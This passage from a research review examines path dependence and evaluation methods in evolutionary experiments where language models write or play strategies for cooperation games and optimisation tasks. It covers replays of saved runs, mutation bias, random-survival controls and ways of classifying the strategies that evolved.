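A cooperative population could undergo the same kind of hidden change. Drift from tit for tat towards always cooperate leaves payoffs unchanged until a defector arrives, so payoffs alone would not reveal it before then. Restarting the run from successive generations would reveal it, because cooperation would collapse more often in restarts from later generations.

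### Deleted code that comes back

EvoTrace, a collection by Pelleriti and colleagues, contains the programs, prompts, scores and lines of descent from 121 runs of four systems. The runs cover six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with 100 search steps per run. The researchers also wrote EvoReplay, software that can restart and alter parts of these runs.

The best program in a run was usually a few steps from the starting program, with a median of six in mathematics and four in the contest problems. Most of each run therefore went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. Because so few steps led to the best program, it matters whether the search could easily have found them again.

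In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code added to new programs restored lines that had been deleted from an ancestor, typically five search steps earlier. In one run, the model changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later changed it back, and then deleted and restored it again.

The main text describes the restored lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ in their numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower. The rate rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase is expected, because deleted lines accumulate during a run and give new lines more to match.

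This is evidence against a strong form of path dependence, in which a search that drops an idea can never recover it. But the figure describes added lines, not deleted ones, so it doesn't show how many lost ideas return. In a game, recovering the code may also come too late. For example, defectors might already have taken over by the time a program regains its rule for retaliating.

### Rerunning the prompt behind a breakthrough

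Pelleriti and colleagues tested how repeatable single steps are. They chose 36 programs that they describe as breakthroughs and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten more times. Almost all the new programs ran, but almost none had the same text as the original. In the median case, they reached 0.76 of the original's score.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. The ratio doesn't establish this, because it compares total scores without accounting for the parent program's score. If a parent scores 0.90 and its breakthrough child scores 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent, and even one that scores 0.90 reproduces none of the gain. One published example reached 0.96 of the original score, but the researchers label it a return to the parent. Two other examples are labeled neutral and a regression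 in their names, so the 36 cases may not all be breakthroughs.

The test also stops after one step. It shows that the same history can lead to many different next programs, but it doesn't continue the search from them. Only a longer replay would show whether small differences disappear within a few steps or lead to an entirely different outcome.

### How much tuning alone can achieve

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only their numerical constants, such as step sizes and the number of attempts. A language model picked out the constants, a median of six per program. A standard optimisation method then tried 24 combinations of values, eight chosen at random and 16 guided by earlier results.

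Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and the tuned score was at least as high in 13. In the most extreme case, the original run had ended at 0.521, and one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886 after tuning.

On these mathematical tasks, a short round of tuning could often do most of what the later part of a run did. Runs that continued differently from the same earlier program could have reached similar scores. Two runs can also end with different scores only because one found better constants, so a difference in scores is weak evidence that they discovered different methods.

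Constants can matter much more in a social dilemma. For example, raising generous tit for tat's forgiveness rate from 30% to 40% doesn't change the program's structure, but it puts the rate above the one-in-three limit, so an opponent can profit from occasional defections.

Scores can also hide differences between programs on the contest problems. On one problem, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improved their scores on the public tests, but on the hidden tests OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. A strategy tested only against its current opponents could fail in the same way against a new one.

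### Ten runs with similar scores

Some evidence suggests that a run's history matters less. In *ReVEL*, Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve rules for packing items into bins and planning routes between cities, and repeated the main experiments ten times. The table shows the percentage difference between the results and a reference value.

| | Average gap | Standard deviation |
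|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, capacity 100, 10,000 items | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Bin packing, capacity 500, 5,000 items | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Route planning, 20 cities | 6.72 | 0.12 |
| Route planning, 100 cities | 13.83 | 1.96 |
| Route planning, 200 cities | 12.54 | 2.03 |

Van and colleagues conclude that chance affects a run's path more than its final quality. The packing results support this, although the runs' perfect agreement at capacity 500 means little, because a simple hand-written rule also scored 0.50. The runs varied more in route planning. With 100 cities, the three systems in the main comparison differed by 1.6 percentage points, less than one standard deviation across ReVEL's runs. According to *TurboEvolve* (2026), runs can differ so much that checking whether an improvement is real takes substantial resources.

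The comparison covers only scores, so the ten runs may have produced ten different rules. If the rules were similar, the reason could be the language model's tendency to write similar programs, since Gurkan and colleagues saw programs converge even without selection.

ReVEL also scores each candidate independently of the others and keeps the ten best rules from the old and new ones combined, so its best score on the training problems can't fall. Under those conditions, an unlucky run can still catch up. A game with selection on payoffs usually has neither feature, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a run that reaches universal defection may stay there. An average over runs can then be misleading. If half the runs earn 3 points per round and half earn 1, the average is 2, which no run earned.

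### Conversations that drift apart

Language models may add another source of path dependence when they work through a long conversation. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, evolve the starting conditions of coding agents, which consist of a task prompt and, usually, files from earlier agents. They explain that an agent rereads its conversation at every turn, so a small early difference, such as which file it opens first, can influence everything that follows. An agent also tends to keep refining its initial approach.

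This mechanism is plausible, but Tan and colleagues label their diagram of it schematic and did not measure the effect. Their system tries to limit such drift by starting new conversations each generation and passing on work only as files. The same idea could apply to players that keep a long record of a game in their prompts.

Each run had three parallel places in its population, and an early lead by one of them often didn't last. In the 14 runs that lasted at least ten generations, the place leading at the midpoint finished first six times, when chance would give about five. The places weren't fully independent, though, because agents could inherit files from more than one of them.

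### Replaying the evolution of cooperation

No one appears to have published a replay experiment on a population of language-model strategies that evolved to cooperate. The robot study repeated whole runs but did not restart them from saved generations.

In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Granato and Kümmerli (2017) began with bacteria that had evolved into partial cheats, which produced less of an iron-collecting substance that benefits the whole group. They put these bacteria into conditions that had favoured cooperation in earlier work. After about 200 generations, they tested 720 descendants and found no return to full cooperation. A language model might overcome such an obstacle more easily because it can write a reciprocal strategy in one step, but only if its prompt and tendencies lead it to do so.

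A replay would need a complete snapshot of the population. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend saving one especially for game-playing agents, because a single successful strategy is hard to interpret without its opponents. The snapshot should include every strategy, the scores and advice that newcomers read, and any stored moves. In Suzuki and Arita's model, for example, a restart without the stored moves would begin with a different population.

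Researchers using conventional algorithms can save space by recording little at first, then repeating any interesting run exactly from its random seed and recording it in full. This generally won't work with a language model, so they have to save everything during the original run. Huynh and colleagues ran sets of ten identical games at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and got an average of 5.5 different records per set. At 0.7, a more random setting, the average was 6.6.

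Replays are still possible despite this variation, because restarts are supposed to differ from the original in their chance events, but unaltered restarts are essential for comparison. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) demonstrates this method in a social deduction game, without evolution. The experiment saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed them with one player's speech rewritten. Control replays with no rewriting measured how much the model varied by itself. The replays also shared stored answers up to the first rewritten speech, which removed differences unrelated to the change.

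The same approach could separate the effects of chance in selection from those of chance in the model's answers. In one set of restarts, the program would draw new random numbers for selection but reuse the model's stored answers whenever a request was repeated. In another, it would keep the random numbers for selection but ask the model for new answers. The separation would be imperfect because once the population changes, the program makes requests that have no stored answer.

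Suzuki and Arita's published trial collapsed between about generations 850 and 900, so restarting it repeatedly from generation 850 would be a good first test. If nearly all the restarts also collapsed within 50 generations, the population was already vulnerable, perhaps because a lenient personality had spread. If only one in 20 did, an unusual mutant or bad luck in selection probably caused the original collapse.

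The cost is manageable for short runs. In the Donor Game, twenty restarts from each of the first nine generations would require 900 more generations, or about $900 with Claude and $8 with Gemini at the original prices. Researchers could spend less by first restarting from a few widely spaced generations, then from more generations in the interval where the odds change most. The original model must still be available, so open models that researchers can store themselves are safer.

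## Comparing the experiments and analysing what evolved

The main cooperation experiments differ so much in design that a rise in cooperation can mean something different in each.

| Experiment | What players inherit | Who supplies new strategies | Selection rule | Population | Duration | Runs | Stability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Arita | A sentence about personality | Llama 2 rewrites the sentences | Roulette wheel | 30 | 1,000 generations | 10, later 15 | Mistakes; a version with random mutation |
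| Vallinder and Hughes | Written advice | A model modifies the survivors' advice | Richest half survives | 12 | 10 generations | 5 per model | None |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | A label for an attitude | Nobody; two models wrote the programs in advance | Moran process | 12 | Until one label is left | 100 per condition | Mistakes; two starting mixes; 11 human-written opponents |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | The kind of player | Nobody; some players are live models | Copies scaled by squared relative score | 24 in most runs | 5 phases | 7 in total | One run with a random player re-added |
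| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Labels for a model and an attitude | Nobody; mutation switches labels | Fermi imitation | 512 | 2,000 generations | 100 per condition | Constant mutation among six types; three selection strengths |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | One of three objectives | Kimi K2 rewrites programs between games | Replicator dynamics, calculated afterwards | Very large | 10 rewriting rounds | 10 per pairing | Calculated invasion among three types |
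| Gallego, first study | One program for everyone | A model rewrites the program | None between players | 10 | 3 rewrites | 3 per condition | None |

None of these experiments calculated the best reply to its most common strategy, and none let a lenient strategy spread before adding defectors.

Only the first two combine selection between players with a language model that keeps writing new strategies. They are also the hardest to interpret, because cooperation in them can have at least four sources. Selection may favour it, or the model may tend to make strategies more cooperative when it rewrites them. The initial strategies may already have been cooperative. The model may also have reproduced a famous strategy, such as tit for tat, from its training data.

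### Cooperation without selection

A biased mutation operator can make a population look as if it had evolved to cooperate. Suppose payoffs have no effect on who reproduces. In each generation, mutation makes 3% of selfish strategies cooperative and 1% of cooperative strategies selfish. If x is the share of cooperators, a large population stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

0.03(1 − x) = 0.01x

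The solution is x = 0.75, so the population settles at 75% cooperators whatever its starting point. If everyone is selfish at first, cooperators make up 25% after ten generations, 65% after 50 and 74% after 100. A ten-generation experiment would show a steady rise that looks just like adaptation.

Selection against cooperation might not prevent this. If cooperators leave 5% fewer copies than selfish players, the same mutation rates still keep the population at about 45% cooperators, which biologists call a mutation-selection balance. In a population of 12, chance would often make all the players the same type, so single runs could end near 0% or 100% cooperators even though the long-run average without selection is 75%.

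Some evidence suggests that selection matters. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and others in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. If both versions used the same mutation operator, the operator's bias alone can't explain the difference.

### Choosing the survivors at random

The most direct control is to repeat an experiment with random survival. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in a simulated market where 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent earned 100 units per answer. There were two versions of the market. One charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them only for writing, at one unit per token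 (roughly a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt.

The control runs had no money. The program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
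|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random survival | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control runs, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but without the control runs a researcher would have credited selection with the market's full rise from 37% to 94%. The bias probably contributed less than 29 points in the market, because only about 19 new agents entered per run, compared with 48 in the control runs.

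The market that charged for tokens gives stronger evidence of selection, because its agents changed in the opposite direction from those in the control runs. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened under random survival.

Those agents' accuracy collapsed even though they were not penalised for wrong answers, because prompts that make the model write less also make it calculate worse. Cooperation could likewise rise or fall as a side effect of selection on another trait.

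The control is harder to apply to the Donor Game, where newcomers see the survivors' final scores. Even if survival were random, the model could still follow the advice of the highest-scoring survivors, so selection would occur within the mutation step. Comparing runs with and without the scores would show how large this effect is.

### Testing newcomers against a fixed population

With random survival, average donations are also hard to interpret in games where players react to one another. One generous newcomer can raise everyone's donations, so the average reflects both new strategies and old players' responses to them. The fixed background population that Vallinder and Hughes suggest would separate these effects.

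A researcher could take one survivor's strategy, have the language model modify it 100 times, and let the original and all 100 versions play the same 11 unchanging partners. If the new versions gave more on average than the original, the language model would have a bias towards generosity. The test would need several original strategies, since a very generous one leaves little room for an increase. In Suzuki and Arita's model, the program stores 16 moves for every sentence, so the researcher could count the cooperative moves before and after each rewrite without running any games.

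Willis and colleagues also measured how cooperative the first sample was before simulating any evolution. They tested groups with every mix of a model's selfish and collective programs, drawing 200 samples per mix. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish programs still did well, while groups with mostly selfish GPT-5.4 Mini programs earned almost the minimum. If a population that started with Gemini's programs later cooperated, much of that cooperation would have been there from the start.

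### Disguised games

Willis and colleagues (2025) used prose prompts that disguised the game by leaving out game-theory vocabulary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still produced typical game-theory strategies and seemed to recognise the situation's structure. The disguise was only partial, because a second prompt explained the actual game before the models wrote their final strategies.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the name of a game affects how much models contribute. Their original prompt called the game a "collective-risk social dilemma" and used words such as "disaster". With neutral wording, four of the five models contributed about as much as before at low and high risk. The name therefore does not explain why those models contributed, though they could still have recognised the rules.

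A better test would use a game in which the famous strategy is a poor choice, such as one with matches short enough for a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting to invade tit for tat. A model that writes tit for tat as often for these matches as for much longer ones is probably recalling it. No cooperation experiment in the table includes this comparison.

A strategy resists invaders equally well whether it is recalled or newly invented. Recall therefore weakens the claim that evolution discovered cooperation more than the claim that the cooperation is stable.

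### Tracing changes in code and text

Some methods track how the written strategies change. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025) combine a family tree of programs with measurements of their code. Each point in the graph is a program, with its score and features such as its length, how deeply its conditions are nested and how many separate paths run through it. Arrows lead from parents to children. To draw the graph, they reduce the features to two dimensions and use larger points for programs that served as parents more often.

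They applied the method to programs for optimisation problems, including bin packing and route planning. The code tended to grow more complex with repeated prompting, which sometimes made it perform worse. Different models also produced code in recognisably different styles.

This suggests caution about the Donor Game. The published strategies became more complex between the first and tenth generations with all three models, including GPT-4o, whose agents gave less and less. The added detail may largely reflect how models rewrite text, so it is weak evidence that the agents developed better norms.

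A Code Evolution Graph could show when a lineage of programs lost its retaliation rule, but only if the loss changed the code's structure. Tit for tat and its exact opposite can have the same length, nesting and number of paths, and the graph would then plot them at the same point.

Suzuki and Arita used text embeddings to track the agents' personality descriptions. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted the population's average every ten generations. The path shows when the wording changed and whether separate trials reached similar wording. But the average embedding of very different descriptions may not be close to any of them, and agents with similar descriptions can make different moves.

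Behavioural fingerprints avoid that last problem because they record behaviour directly. When Willis and colleagues reduced their fingerprints to two dimensions, the first accounted for 61% of the variation and mostly reflected how often a program cooperates. The second accounted for 9% and reflected how the program responds to cooperation.

The second dimension can matter more for stability. One program might cooperate when at least two of its three opponents cooperated in the last round, and another when fewer than two did. From the second round on, each cooperates after half of the possible histories, but the first rewards cooperation and the second exploits it.

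### When wording and behaviour disagree

A word can look important just because it appeared in a successful sentence. "Propensity" ranked first for mutual cooperation in Suzuki and Arita's preprint, at 85% of rounds. The word has no cooperative meaning, but it appeared in "Cooperative Team Player with a Propensity for Selflessness", a personality that sustained very high mutual cooperation.

Explicit instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Han and colleagues told models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish instruction. With larger penalties, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more with the cooperative instruction, but Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 still cooperated more with the selfish one. The selfish instruction raised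 Qwen3's cooperation by 68 percentage points with these penalties.

The cause is unknown. If an evolutionary experiment used such a model, a request to make a personality more selfish could make the population more cooperative. The researcher could not detect this by reading the evolved sentences and would have to test how agents play when given them.

### Recognising a strategy from its moves

When a model plays live, researchers have no program to inspect and have to infer its strategy from its moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated games played by four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift), in some cases with 5% of moves altered. They trained classifiers to tell the strategies apart, then applied the best one to games between language models.

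The main weakness is that the true strategy may not be on the list. Han and colleagues therefore first checked which of the four rules matched a ten-round game exactly, and used a classifier only when this did not identify a single rule. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on artificial games. But 95% of the real games it labelled tit for tat, and 97% of those it labelled win-stay lose-shift, matched none of the four rules exactly. The labels show which rule a game most resembles, but the model may be following a different strategy.

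Short games add another problem, because they may contain no defection that would separate tit for tat from always cooperate.

It can be more informative to measure what a player responds to. Let p(CD) be the chance that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] / 2

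persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] / 2

Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, and a player that always repeats its own last move has the reverse. In Han and colleagues' games, persistence was higher than reciprocity for all five models, so the models' own previous moves mattered more than their partners'. This isn't true of every model and prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros's averages for GPT-4o mini in their longer games give a reciprocity of about 0.54 and a persistence of about 0.37.

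### The same average from different players

A group's average behaviour can look realistic even when its members' behaviour doesn't. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The network was either a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, or uneven, where people had between two and 16. In the control games, the connections changed every round.

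They tried nine open models and chose the version of Llama 4 whose average came closest to the human data on the lattice. The table shows how often individuals cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

| | Humans, average | Humans, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lattice | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Fixed uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
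| Changing lattice | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Changing uneven network | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Cooperation in the model groups fell early and then steadied, as it did in the human groups. But cooperation rates varied much less between agents than between people, except in the fixed uneven network. On the fixed lattice, the spread was close to the roughly 6.4 percentage points expected by chance if every player cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones, but the models still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

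The spread matters for evolution because selection acts on differences between players. If every player cooperates at random 30% of the time, selection cannot change the population until a mutant appears. If instead 30% of players always cooperate and the rest always defect, the average is the same but selection starts to change the population at once.

### Cooperation without adaptation

Players can also cooperate without responding to the incentives. Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a collective risk game, where a group that contributes too little may lose its savings. At every risk level above zero, four of the five models contributed about 20 of their 40 units, an equal share of the target. When the risk was zero and contributing could only waste money, four of the five still contributed, with averages from 18 to 37 units.

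Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered reduced the zero-risk contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to almost nothing, but Grok 4.20 still contributed 37 units.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the group could not reach its target. Once this was certain from the game's history, Claude and Gemini practically stopped contributing, while Qwen3 and Grok each gave away another 11 or 12 units on average. The models played the best reply in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 it was the equal share that they tended to contribute anyway.

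Several models correctly answered separate questions about which option paid more, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. A model's correct explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it will play.

Researchers could test evolved populations in similar ways. In the Donor Game, for example, they could change the multiplier from 2 to 0.5, so that each donation destroys half of what the donor gives. If agents kept giving generously, their generosity would be a habit that had little to do with the benefits of cooperation.

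### Comparing models with an evolutionary baseline

A conventional simulation of the same game can show what selection alone would do. Han and colleagues used this approach when they multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this changes only the units, but Grok's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% across the factors, and Claude's from 37% to 45%.

The payoff scale does matter under Fermi imitation, where larger payoffs strengthen selection. Han and colleagues simulated 100 players with the four classic strategies and found that always defect became more common as the scale increased. Its share was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 versions they tried. In the models' games, play resembling always defect became less common as the scale increased, on average across all five models.

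This shows that the models don't behave like a population under stronger selection. There was no reason to expect them to, because the simulation describes strategies replacing one another, while each language model stayed the same throughout. As Han and colleagues say, the comparison is descriptive and doesn't identify a cause.

The baseline would be more useful in an experiment where language-model strategies evolve. Researchers could multiply the payoffs in the prompt by ten and divide β by ten, which leaves the strength of selection unchanged. Any systematic difference in the results would then come from how the model responds to the larger numbers.

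### Exploiters written on purpose

Researchers have working methods to measure mutation bias, responses to incentives and differences between wording and behaviour, although some come from outside evolutionary experiments on cooperation. The fixed-population test is still a proposal, and nobody has found a reliable way to rule out recall.

There is also no published test in which a language model studies an evolved cooperative population, writes a strategy to exploit it, and lets that strategy reproduce in that population. Separate studies have tested parts of this. Hennes and colleagues had a model write programs to beat the current mix of opponents in rock-paper-scissors and poker, and Zhu and colleagues added defectors to groups of agents that didn't evolve.

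To combine them, a researcher could give a model the most common strategy, ask for many exploiters, and keep the one that earns the most against the residents. The researcher would then restart the population 100 times with ordinary mutation switched off, adding a single copy of the exploiter each time. In a population of 12, a neutral mutant would take over in about eight of the 100 runs. If the exploiter took over in 20, the residents would clearly be vulnerable. Failing to find a successful exploiter would be stronger evidence that the residents are stable if several different models had written the candidates.
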